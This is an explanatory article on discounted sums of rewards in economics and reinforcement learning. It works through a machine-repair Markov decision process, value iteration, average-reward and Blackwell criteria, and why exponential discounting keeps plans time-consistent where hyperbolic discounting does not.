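# Discounted sums of rewards: why exponential discounting is used and what it implies about preferring rewards sooner

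## What is a discounted sum of rewards?

A discounted sum of rewards combines rewards received at different times into a single number, giving later rewards less weight. Economists use such sums to describe how people and governments weigh the present against the future. Computer scientists use them in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from numerical rewards. Both fields usually use exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same number for each step of delay. This number is called the discount factor, written γ (gamma), and lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 90% of its size after one step of delay, 81% after two, and about 73% after three.

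### A machine that wears out

Suppose a workshop owns one machine. Each morning the machine is either good or worn, and the owner decides whether to run it or repair it that day. Running a good machine brings a reward of 10, and running a worn one brings 5. Repairing the machine brings a reward of −30, but the machine is good again the next morning. A good machine that runs today has a one in ten chance of being worn tomorrow, and a worn machine stays worn until someone repairs it. A reward is a number that measures how good one step is for the agent, which is whoever or whatever makes the decisions.

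This problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the future depends only on the present state and action, so the owner does not need to remember how the machine became worn. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. There is no point in repairing a good machine, so only two policies matter in the workshop, never repairing and repairing whenever the machine is worn.

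Say the owner never repairs, and the machine happens to be good today and tomorrow and worn from then on. The rewards run 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and so on without end. Their discounted sum is the return:

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Every term after r₀ contains at least one γ. Taking that γ outside a bracket leaves, inside the bracket, exactly the return that the agent would compute tomorrow. So the return has a recursive form, this step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step:

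G₀ = r₀ + γG₁

With γ = 0.9, the endless run of 5s is worth 50 on the day it starts, because the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … add up to 10. One day earlier, the return is 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, and today it is 10 + 0.9 × 55 = 59.5. Adding up the discounted rewards directly gives the same answer, 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 50 = 59.5.

The owner cannot know in advance when the machine will wear out, so what she can compare is expected returns. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, and it obeys the same recursion with an average over what may happen next. If she never repairs, then V(worn) = 5 + γV(worn), and V(good) = 10 + γ[0.9 V(good) + 0.1 V(worn)]. Those are two equations in two unknowns. Solving them, and the matching pair for the other policy, gives these values:

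| Policy | γ = 0.9, good | γ = 0.9, worn | γ = 0.99, good | γ = 0.99, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 76.3 | 50.0 | 545.9 | 500.0 |
| Repair when worn | 67.0 | 30.3 | 639.7 | 603.3 |

With the same machine, the owner does better never to repair it once it is worn if γ = 0.9, but to repair it every time if γ = 0.99. The best choice changes at a γ of about 0.96. This example involves two tasks that reinforcement learning researchers call prediction, which is working out the expected return of a fixed policy, and control, which is finding the best policy (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

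### How fast the weights fall

The numbers 0.9 and 0.99 look close together, and they describe very different agents.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after 10 steps | 0.349 | 0.904 |
| Weight after 50 steps | 0.0052 | 0.605 |
| Weight after 100 steps | 0.000027 | 0.366 |
| Half-life | 6.6 steps | 69 steps |
| Total weight of all steps, 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 100 |
| Discount rate per step, (1−γ)/γ | 11.1% | 1.01% |

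A reward of 100 units that is 50 steps away is worth about 0.5 units now to an agent with γ = 0.9, and about 60.5 units to an agent with γ = 0.99. The half-life is the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight. Solving γᵗ = ½ gives a half-life of t = ln(½)/ln γ.

The total weight, 1/(1−γ), is also called the effective horizon because it roughly measures how far ahead rewards still matter to an agent. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, but the first 10 steps carry only about 65% of the total weight, and the first 30 carry about 96%. *Predicting Periodicity with Temporal Difference Learning* (De Asis, Bennett and Sutton, 2018) likewise describes the discount parameter as adjusting an agent's horizon of interest.

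They call that parameter a discount rate, which is common in reinforcement learning but can mislead readers who come from economics. Economists use "discount rate" for a rate per period, like an interest rate. Collins, in an online text on behavioural economics, gives the usual conversion, in which the discount factor equals 1/(1 + rate). A higher discount rate therefore means a lower discount factor and a less patient agent.

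The value of a long stream of rewards is very sensitive to γ when γ is near 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant, never-ending reward by over 10%, because the total weight goes from 100 to about 111. Few people who choose a discount factor by feel could say which of those two values they meant. Moving γ from 0.900 to 0.901 raises the total by only 1%, from 10 to 10.1. The total depends on the gap between γ and 1, and the move from 0.990 to 0.991 cuts that gap by a tenth, from 0.010 to 0.009.

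### A discount factor belongs to a step length

How quickly a given γ discounts future rewards depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 days for an agent that acts once a day and about seven seconds for one that acts ten times a second. Pitis compares this with interest on a loan, where the annual rate is a larger number than the monthly rate.

Converting γ from one step length to another means raising it to a power. Two half-day steps must together discount a reward as much as one full-day step, so the half-day factor is the square root of the full-day factor. The workshop's 0.9 per day becomes about 0.949 per half day, or 0.9956 per hour. If the owner switched to half-day steps but kept γ at 0.9, her half-life would fall from 6.6 days to 3.3, so the change in step length alone would make her less patient.

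The rewards need rescaling too. A machine that brings 10 a day brings about 5 each half day, and the endless stream is then worth about 97 instead of 100. The value falls slightly because half of each day's reward now arrives half a day later than in the daily model.

### Where the rule came from

Economists studied choice over time for a century before anyone wrote down a constant discount factor. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the subject to John Rae, a Scottish economist who in 1834 explained saving by several motives: concern for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, and the appeal of immediate pleasure. Later writers added to the list. In 1937 Paul Samuelson published a five-page article that combined all these motives into a single number, the discount factor.

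Samuelson did so while trying to measure utility, the economist's term for how good an outcome is for a person. In particular, he wanted to measure how much utility a person draws from each further unit of income. Choices made at a single date show only which options a person prefers, not by how much. So he imagined a person who receives a sum of money at the start of a period and spreads her spending over that period. An observer who knew how she weighted later utility could infer the shape of her utility function from the pattern of her spending. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that discounted utility was only a step in this procedure. Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". In his continuous-time version, utility at date t has the weight e^(−πt), where π is the discount rate. This is exponential discounting with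 γ = e^(−π).

Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises a sum of this form, and he denied any connection between utility as he defined it and a measure of welfare. He also noted that a person who discounts in this way will not revise her spending plan when she reconsiders it later, which others have since made a leading argument for the rule. Frederick and colleagues report that, despite his reservations, economists adopted the model almost immediately, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. They attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, since there was no evidence for it at the time.

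The version used in reinforcement learning also comes from mathematics and operations research. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced two-player games played in steps, where the players' moves determine both the current reward and the probabilities of the next state. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, call these the first general dynamic model of a game and credit Shapley with proving that competitive stochastic games have a discounted value. According to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), Shapley assumed that play ends with probability 1. A constant chance of ending at each step reduces the expected value of later rewards much as γ does. A stochastic game in which only one player has choices is a Markov decision process.

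Richard Bellman arrived at the same object by studying planning. His *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) sets out a theory of multistage decisions in which a few state variables describe the system at each stage. *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) studies a recurrence in which the best total over N steps comes from the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected total over the remaining steps. The recurrence arose from an equipment-replacement problem similar to the workshop example above. Ronald Howard and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the model to practical problems, and his *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (1964) lists maintenance, replacement, marketing, finance and inventory control among its uses. In the early 1960s, the statistician David Blackwell studied which policies remain best as γ approaches 1.

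### Discounting money and discounting reward

Samuelson's model has two rates. The person discounts future utility at rate π, and her unspent income earns interest at rate r. Under her best plan, she spends evenly over the whole period if r equals π. If r is higher, she spends less now and more later, because the interest she earns by waiting more than makes up for her discounting of later utility. Samuelson proposed measuring a person's π experimentally by finding the interest rate at which her spending stays level.

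Someone who cares about next year's wellbeing as much as this year's will still discount money. If a bank pays 5% interest, she should refuse to swap $100 today for $103 in a year, because she could deposit the $100 and have $105 by then. She may also expect to be richer next year, in which case an extra dollar would add less to her wellbeing then. These are good reasons to value a later dollar less than a present one, but not to value a later hour of happiness less. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" to cover every reason for caring less about a future consequence, and "time preference" to mean a preference for immediate utility over delayed utility. Philosophers and economists speak of "pure time preference" when the delay alone accounts for the lower weight.

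A reward in an MDP normally measures utility rather than money. If the workshop's rewards are dollars of profit, a γ of 1/1.05 per year may simply reflect a bank interest rate of 5%. If they measure how good a day is for the owner, the interest rate is irrelevant to γ, and giving later days less weight needs some other justification. Pitis notes that reinforcement learning has historically used a constant γ for practical reasons, and that nobody had established whether it suits a general-purpose agent.

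Anyone who sets γ = 0.99 therefore makes three claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

1. Later rewards should count for less than equal rewards now. Many curves satisfy this, among them hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight at delay t is 1/(1 + kt), with k a positive constant, and falls steeply at first and slowly afterwards.
2. The decline should be exponential, so that every step of delay takes away the same fraction of what is left. This fixes the shape of the curve and leaves its steepness open.
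3. γ should have some particular value for a step of a given length. In the workshop this claim alone decides whether anyone ever repairs the machine.

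## Does an unending sum of rewards need a discount factor?

The usual first reason for discounting is that an endless sum of rewards may have no finite value. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step forever and another earns 2. The second is better, since it has earned twice as much after any number of steps. But both undiscounted sums are infinite, so comparing totals cannot distinguish the policies. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the policies are worth 10 and 20, and every other γ below 1 also makes the second worth twice the first.

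### A finite total and a shrinking error

The total stays finite as long as the rewards themselves have a limit. If no reward is larger in size than Rmax, the reward at step t adds at most γᵗRmax to the return, and so

|G₀| ≤ Rmax(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Rmax/(1−γ)

The largest reward in the workshop, in absolute value, is the 30 that a repair costs, so with γ = 0.9 every return lies between −300 and 300. Starting the same sum at step τ shows that the rewards from that step on change the return by at most γ^τ Rmax/(1−γ). An owner who wants her values right to within 1 unit can therefore ignore everything after the first 55 days if γ = 0.9, and after the first 797 if γ = 0.99.

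Discounting also gives a simple way to compute the best values. The method, value iteration, starts from any guess V at the value of each state. It then replaces every guess with the best available total of reward now and discounted guess for the next state:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

This replacement is the Bellman update, and applying it once to all the states is a sweep. Repeated sweeps must arrive at the right answer. To see why, take two guesses, V and W, and let e be the largest gap between them in any state. For a fixed action, the rewards cancel, and the expected next values differ by at most e, because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. The two brackets therefore differ by at most γe. If the matching entries of two lists differ by at most γe, so do their largest entries, so TV and TW differ by at most γe in every state.

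Now let W be the true best values, which the update leaves unchanged. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by γ or less. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. In the workshop with γ = 0.9, a starting guess of zero for both states is off by at most 76.3, the value of a good machine. The largest error falls to 66.3 after one sweep and 57.8 after two. To be sure of reducing the error to a thousandth of its starting size, the owner needs enough sweeps k that γᵏ ≤ 1/1000, which is 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99.

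At γ = 1, the proof shows only that the gap does not grow. If the owner raises every guess by 7, every updated value also rises by 7, so the gap never closes. Basic value iteration without discounting may therefore fail to converge, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*.

### When waiting always pays

Without discounting, a problem can have no best policy even when every total reward is finite. For example, an agent might be able to take a prize once, with the prize worth n/(n+1) after n waits, so its value starts at 0 and rises to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Waiting itself brings no reward. Any policy that takes the prize is worse than one that waits one step longer, but a policy that always waits gets nothing.

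With a discount factor, stopping after n waits is worth γⁿ × n/(n+1). For γ = 0.9 the first few values are:

| Waits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted prize | 0.450 | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.492 |

The agent should stop after three waits. Comparing each value with the next shows that, after n waits, another wait increases the discounted value only if (n+1)² is less than 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 the best stopping point is nine or ten waits, which tie, and with γ = 0.9999 it is 99 or 100. Discounting gives an answer, but the choice between three waits and a hundred depends only on γ, since nothing in the description of the prize favours either.

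Discounting guarantees a finite total only when something else keeps the rewards from growing too fast. Suppose the prize is worth 1 at first and doubles with each wait. With γ = 0.9, stopping after n waits is worth 0.9ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1.8ⁿ, which grows without bound, so there is again no best time to stop. A γ below 1/2 would make the agent take the prize at once. But if the prize grew like 2 to the power n², its discounted value would grow without bound for every positive γ. The bound Rmax/(1−γ) fails in these cases because the rewards have no maximum.

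### How little convergence settles

If rewards are bounded and the task never ends, any nonnegative weights with a finite sum will keep the total finite, so exponential discounting is only one of many options. An agent could give full weight to the first hundred steps and none to the rest, or weight the reward at delay t by 1/((t+1)(t+2)), since those weights add up to 1. Requiring a finite total does rule out hyperbolic weights, 1/(1+kt), because their sum is infinite. But it doesn't determine the size of γ, as 0.5 and 0.999999 both give finite totals. It doesn't even require each reward to count for less than the one before, because the weights could rise for fifty steps before they start to fall.

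Many tasks do not need a discount factor to keep the total reward finite. A game of chess ends, and so does a robot's attempt to cross a room if a clock stops it after a minute. Reinforcement learning researchers call such tasks "episodic" and call tasks that never end "continuing". If an episodic task is sure to end within a fixed number of steps, its undiscounted total is a finite sum. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces the discount factor γ as a way to keep an infinite sum bounded, then adds that in practice people often use it in episodic tasks too. Discounting in an episodic task changes the agent's objective. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an agent that earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 if the agent arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it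 takes 17. Someone may well want the agent to hurry, but that is a separate reason for discounting from keeping an infinite sum bounded.

### Average reward

Even without discounting, we can compare the two policies that earn 1 and 2 forever by how much they earn per step. The average reward of a policy is the limit, as T grows, of its expected total reward over the first T steps divided by T. Ronald Howard studied this criterion in 1960, and it is finite for every fixed policy in a finite MDP.

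In the workshop, an owner who never repairs is eventually left with a permanently worn machine, so her long-run average is 5 a day. An owner who repairs every worn machine runs it for ten days on average before it wears out, then spends one day on the repair. Each eleven-day cycle earns 10 × 10 − 30 = 70, or 6.36 a day. Repairing therefore gives the higher average reward. It was also the better choice with γ = 0.99, but not with γ = 0.9.

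Many researchers treat long-run average reward as the real goal. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) runs discounted algorithms and scores them by their average reward. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes the discounted objective as a "crutch" for optimizing long-term average performance.

The drawback is that no finite stretch of rewards affects the average. A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and then 1 per step forever has the same average as one that earns 1 per step from the start. In a task that ends, every policy has an average of zero, because the rewards earned before the end are averaged with an endless run of zeros after it. Dewanto and Gallagher call the criterion underselective for this reason.

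The average can also jump when a policy barely changes. Suppose a machine brings in 10 a day and has a small daily probability of breaking for good, which depends on how the owner runs it. The average is 10 if that probability is exactly zero, but 0 if it is one in a billion. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, warn that such jumps can make learning methods that improve a policy by small steps fail. They add that most recent algorithms for average reward also assume something about the structure of the MDP, such as that every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. Checking that particular assumption is computationally hard even when the whole MDP is known.

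### Between the average and the discounted sum

David Blackwell found a criterion that accounts for both the long-run average reward and the rewards in the early steps. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best, from every state, for all discount factors close enough to 1. He showed in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy.

The proof rests on the way values depend on γ. A policy's values solve a set of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient, so each value is one polynomial in γ divided by another. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials, and unless it is zero everywhere it can be zero at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state. Hence there is a last point at which any two of them change places, and beyond it the ranking stays fixed all the way to 1. In the workshop,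 setting the values of the two policies equal and clearing the fractions gives

73γ² − 143γ + 70 = (γ − 1)(73γ − 70) = 0

The policies therefore change places at γ = 70/73, or about 0.959.

A formula that Blackwell published in the same year shows how his criterion relates to the average. As γ approaches 1, the value of a policy from state s is

V(s) = (average reward)/(1−γ) + bias(s) + terms that vanish

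The bias is the total by which rewards exceed or fall short of the long-run average before the policy reaches its long-run behavior. An owner who never repairs her machine averages 5 a day. If she starts with a good machine, she can expect ten good days, each bringing 5 more than that average, so the bias is 50. At γ = 0.99 the first two terms give 500 + 50 = 550, close to the true value of 545.9.

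When γ is very near 1, the first term outweighs the rest, so the policy with the higher average wins. If two averages are equal, the bias decides, and if the biases are also equal, the next term does. In 1969 Arthur Veinott defined a sequence of criteria based on this ordering, numbered from −1. A policy π* meets criterion n if, for every other policy π and every state, the quantity (V_π*(s) − V_π(s))/(1−γ)ⁿ has a limit of at least zero as γ approaches 1. Criterion −1 is average reward, and criterion 0 adds the bias. Each criterion is at least as strict as the one before, and a policy that meets them all is Blackwell optimal. Veinott showed that it is enough to check the criteria up to n equal to the number of states.

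The higher criteria matter in tasks that end. Suppose one route to the end gives a reward of 2 immediately, and another gives 1 now and 1 on the next step. Both have a long-run average of 0 and a total of 2, so they tie under criteria −1 and 0. The discounted difference is 2 − (1 + γ) = 1 − γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, and the quicker route is better under criterion 1. Blackwell optimality therefore still favors earlier rewards, but only to break ties. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with three policies, two of which always succeed while the third sometimes fails. Once γ is high enough, the best policy is whichever of the two that always succeed takes fewer steps on average.

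Blackwell's theorem requires a finite number of states. The example with a prize worth n/(n+1) after n waits has infinitely many, because it needs a separate state for each number of waits. As γ approaches 1, the best number of waits grows without limit, so no single policy stays best.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

If an agent's designer knew the largest γ at which the ranking of policies changes, she could solve an ordinary discounted problem with any higher γ and get a policy that is also best for average reward. Raising γ until the policy seems to settle is not a reliable way to find that point. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, for any finite list of points between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the best policy switches back and forth between two policies at exactly those points.

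In another example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses once among three options. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately, the second gives 0, then 6, then −8, and the third gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Their discounted values are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first option is best for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third is also worth exactly 1, so a program that solves the problem there may return the third, which is worse at every higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which is 3/4 here. Earlier authors, including Dewanto and Gallagher, used a definition that gives 1/2.

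They also prove the first upper limit on this number that holds for every finite MDP whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. The polynomial that compares two policies always has a root at γ = 1, as it does in the workshop. A result from number theory gives a minimum distance between two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so any other root below 1 must be at least that far from it. The limit is very conservative. For the workshop, their formula gives a γ within about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ of 1, although any γ above 0.959 would do.

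Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve on this greatly by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Take an MDP with n states, whole-number rewards no larger in size than W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. A discounted optimal policy is sure to be Blackwell optimal if the discount rate (1−γ)/γ is below

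1 / (4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding the half down. With n = 2, W = 30 and M = 10, the workshop's owner needs a rate below 1/3600, or a γ above about 0.9997. The true threshold is a rate of 3/70.

In some problems γ must be that close to 1 or much closer. Allamigeon and colleagues give an example that amounts to the following game. An agent may rest and earn nothing, or accept a reward of −1 to start a run of coin flips. Twenty heads in a row lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and any tail sends the agent back to the start. The agent needs about a million attempts on average to succeed, so playing is worthwhile only if receiving 1 per step forever is worth more than a million. The discount rate must therefore be below about one in a million, even though the problem has only 21 states. At such a rate, value iteration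 could need about seven million sweeps to reduce an error by a factor of a thousand. Linear programming works better, and Grand-Clément and Petrik use it to show that the computing time need only grow polynomially with the size of the problem's description.

The discount rate doesn't need to be nearly as small when transitions aren't random, at least if the goal is only to maximize average reward. In a problem with 21 states, no random transitions, and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, any discount rate below 1/6160 is small enough, according to the bound from Allamigeon and colleagues.

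All these calculations require the transition probabilities, or at least their common denominator, and a learning agent usually has neither. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the critical γ depends on dynamics the agent does not know, and that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

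### Averaging over the long run removes γ

Naik and colleagues also have a more basic objection, which starts from a short calculation. Let d(s) be the fraction of time that a policy spends in state s in the long run. If the agent's state today has this distribution, its state tomorrow has the same one. Now average the policy's discounted values using d as the weights, and replace each value by today's reward plus γ times tomorrow's value:

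Σ d(s)V(s) = Σ d(s)r(s) + γ Σ d(s)V(s)

The first sum on the right is the average reward. The second is the sum on the left again, because tomorrow's states have the same distribution as today's. Rearranging gives

Σ d(s)V(s) = (average reward)/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect their order. Ranking policies by this average therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever the value of γ. Naik and colleagues note that the same holds for any discount weights with a finite sum, so the shape of the discount curve doesn't affect the ranking either.

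In the workshop at γ = 0.9, never repairing has the higher value from either state, yet repairing scores higher when each policy's values are averaged over the states it leads to. An owner who repairs has a good machine on ten days out of eleven, so her values of 67.0 (good) and 30.3 (worn) average about 63.6. An owner who never repairs ends up with a worn machine and a value of 50. Repairing scores higher only because the two policies are judged in different states, and the repairer's are better.

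Naik and colleagues cite the 2018 textbook by their co-author Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto for the conclusion that γ has no effect on this objective and serves only to tune the algorithm. In their own paper, they argue that some such average is unavoidable. Under the standard definition, a best discounted policy must have the highest value in every state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state. In large problems, the agent must use a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, which cannot express every policy. Among the policies it can express, one may be better in some states and another in others.

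An owner who cannot tell a good machine from a worn one is in this position. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, and she is choosing between never repairing and repairing on a random 3% of days.

| Policy | Value if good | Value if worn | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 545.9 | 500.0 | 5.00 |
| Repair on 3% of days | 536.9 | 501.1 | 5.10 |

Neither policy is better in both states, so choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give each state. Naik and colleagues favour weighting the states by their long-run distribution, which makes average reward the objective.

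Naik and colleagues reject ranking policies by their discounted value from the agent's starting state. They argue that a long-lived agent may never return to that state, so the early part of its life deserves no special importance. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also criticizes discounted solutions for being sensitive to where the agent starts. The objective is nonetheless standard, and it does put all policies in a single order. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as an average of one-step rewards over the states the agent visits, with earlier visits counting for more. Those weights depend on γ, so γ does not cancel. Under this objective, if the machine is good today and γ = 0.99, the owner who cannot see its condition should never repair it, even though the other policy has the higher average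 reward.

That complaint has force for a program that will run for years and whose first minutes don't matter. It is weaker for someone making a decision today, because her starting state is the present. If she cares less about later rewards, judging her policy by an average over the states she will occupy in the distant future ignores that preference, because the average gives the present no special weight. An agent that discounts from its current state does give the present special weight, and the calculation cannot show that it is wrong to do so.

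The choice of γ still affects the algorithms people use. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. Common learning methods estimate discounted values and pick the action with the highest estimate in the current state, so the agent takes the 1 if γ is low and waits for the 2 if γ is high.

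## Why exponential decay and not some other curve?

Discount curves of different shapes can keep the total reward finite. The usual argument for an exponential curve is that an agent using a different curve may abandon its own plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

A person who discounts hyperbolically might give a reward t days away the weight D(t) = 1/(1+t). She can choose either a reward of 50 on a certain day or a reward of 100 three days later. The table shows how much she values each reward as the day of the smaller one approaches, and how much an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values each.

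| Days until the smaller reward | 50, hyperbolic | 100, hyperbolic | 50, γ = 0.9 | 100, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 | 29.5 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 65.6 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 |

When the smaller reward of 50 is t days away and the reward of 100 comes three days after it, the hyperbolic discounter prefers the 100 if 100/(4+t) is more than 50/(1+t), which is true when t is greater than 2. She therefore plans to wait for the 100, but changes her mind when the 50 is less than two days away. An exponential discounter values the 100 at 2γ³ times the 50, however far away they are. She always waits if γ is above about 0.794 and never waits if it is below, so no exponential curve produces a reversal.

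### A constant rate of decline

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) asks which discount curves let a person keep to her plans. In its model, she has a fixed stock of consumption to spread over a period, weights utility on each later date by how far away it is, and may revise her plan at any time. Under her best plan, one more unit of consumption has the same weighted value on every date, since otherwise she could gain by moving a unit from one date to another.

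Suppose a person has $110 to spend over three days, and an extra dollar is worth 1/c to her on a day when she is already spending c dollars. Her best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights she gives the days. With the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, she plans to spend $60, $30 and $20. The next morning she has $50 left for two days, which now have the weights 1 and 1/2, so she spends about $33 instead of the planned $30. If she had the exponential weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and started with $70, she would plan to spend $40, $20 and $10. The next morning she would divide the remaining $30 into $20 and $10, as planned.

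The exponential plan survives because the third day counts half as much as the second on both mornings. To turn this into a general rule, take one reward that is s steps away and another that comes t steps after it. Their relative weight is D(s+t)/D(s). When the earlier reward's date arrives, the relative weight is D(t), because a present reward has a weight of 1. If the relative weight is never to change, then

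D(s+t) = D(s)D(t)

If the one-step weight is D(1) = γ, the equation gives D(2) = γ², D(3) = D(2)D(1) = γ³, and D(n) = γⁿ for every whole number n. The weights for two half steps must multiply to γ, so D(½) = √γ, and the same reasoning covers every other fraction. If the curve has no jumps, D(t) = γᵗ for every delay t. Strotz reached the same result with calculus by showing that the discount function must fall at a constant proportional rate.

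The equation does not require γ to be less than 1. An agent with γ = 1 keeps to its plans, and so does one with γ = 1.1, which cares more about later rewards. Consistency therefore supports an exponential shape but gives no reason to discount at all or to prefer one value of γ to another.

The same property makes exponential discounting convenient to compute with. The recursion G₀ = r₀ + γG₁ works because today's weight on each later reward is γ times tomorrow's weight on it. Under a hyperbolic curve this ratio varies from reward to reward, so the best policy from tomorrow onwards may differ depending on whether the agent judges it today or tomorrow, and Bellman updates rely on the two judgments agreeing.

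### Binding oneself and planning around oneself

Reversals can be expensive. Suppose the hyperbolic discounter starts with a claim to the 50. Ten days before the 50 is due, she values the 100 at 2.6 more than the 50, so she would pay up to 2.6 that day to exchange her claim for the 100. One day before the 50 is due, she values it at 5 more than the 100, so she would pay up to 5 to change back. She then has her original claim, minus both payments. If she had foreseen the second exchange, she would not have paid for the first, so the loss requires a lack of foresight as well as a hyperbolic curve.

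Strotz described precommitment as one of two strategies for a person who foresees that her preferences will reverse. She removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. His paper opens with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz saw the same strategy in savings schemes that attract customers despite their low returns. He also took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were certain of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they are not, they will also pay to keep options open.

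The other strategy is consistent planning, in which a person chooses the best plan among those she will actually carry out. Suppose that ten days before the 50 is due, someone offers our hyperbolic discounter a guaranteed 70, to arrive one day after the 50 is due, if she gives up the other two rewards. She values the offer at 70/12, or about 5.8. If she expects to wait for the 100, which she values at 7.1, she refuses the offer, but ten days later she takes the 50. If she knows that she will never wait for the 100, she compares the offer with the 50, which she values at 4.5, and accepts.

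### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Strotz's result depends on several assumptions. The agent judges a plan by a weighted sum of daily utilities, and the weights do not depend on what it consumes. It uses the same discount curve every day and measures delays from that day. Its preferences do not otherwise change with the date of decision, and it learns nothing new. The utility of a day can still be complicated. For example, it may depend on what the agent consumed earlier.

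Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity means that a preference between two dated rewards stays the same when both move by the same delay. If today a person prefers 100 in 13 days to 50 in 10 days, she also prefers 100 in three days to 50 now.
- Time invariance means that she judges delays in the same way on every date. If today she prefers 100 in 13 days to 50 in 10 days, she will say the same next month about delays of 13 and 10 days from then.
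- Time consistency means that her ranking of two rewards on fixed dates does not depend on when she makes it. If today she prefers 100 on 13 March to 50 on 10 March, she still does on 10 March.

Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose a person's preferences are stationary and time invariant, and today she is indifferent between a reward of 50 in 10 days and some larger reward in 13 days. By stationarity, she is also indifferent today between 50 now and the larger reward in three days. By time invariance, she will be indifferent between the same two options when 10 days have passed. The rewards would then arrive on their original dates, so she is time consistent. The other two proofs apply the same steps in a different order. Millner and Heal (2018) extend the result from single rewards to streams of consumption.

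The hyperbolic discounter in the first example uses the same curve every day, so her preferences are time invariant. But they are not stationary, and she reverses her choice. A person can also be inconsistent while discounting exponentially every day. Someone whose γ is 0.9 this week and 0.7 next week has stationary preferences within each week, but she plans to wait for the 100 and then takes the 50. So an exponential curve guarantees consistency only if γ stays the same.

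### Weights tied to calendar dates

An agent can also be consistent without an exponential curve if it gives up time invariance. Strotz points out that the weight he gives to drinking champagne on 26 September could depend on how far away that date is, or on it being his birthday. If only the date matters, the weight does not change as the day approaches.

Suppose an agent gives the fixed weight 1/(s(s+1)) to a reward on day s of its life. The relative weight of any two days then stays the same over time, so the agent never has a reason to abandon a plan. However, its preferences are not stationary. Suppose it must choose between 50 on day s and 100 three days later. Whether it decides on day 1 or on day s, it takes the 50 if s is 6 or less and waits for the 100 if s is 7 or more.

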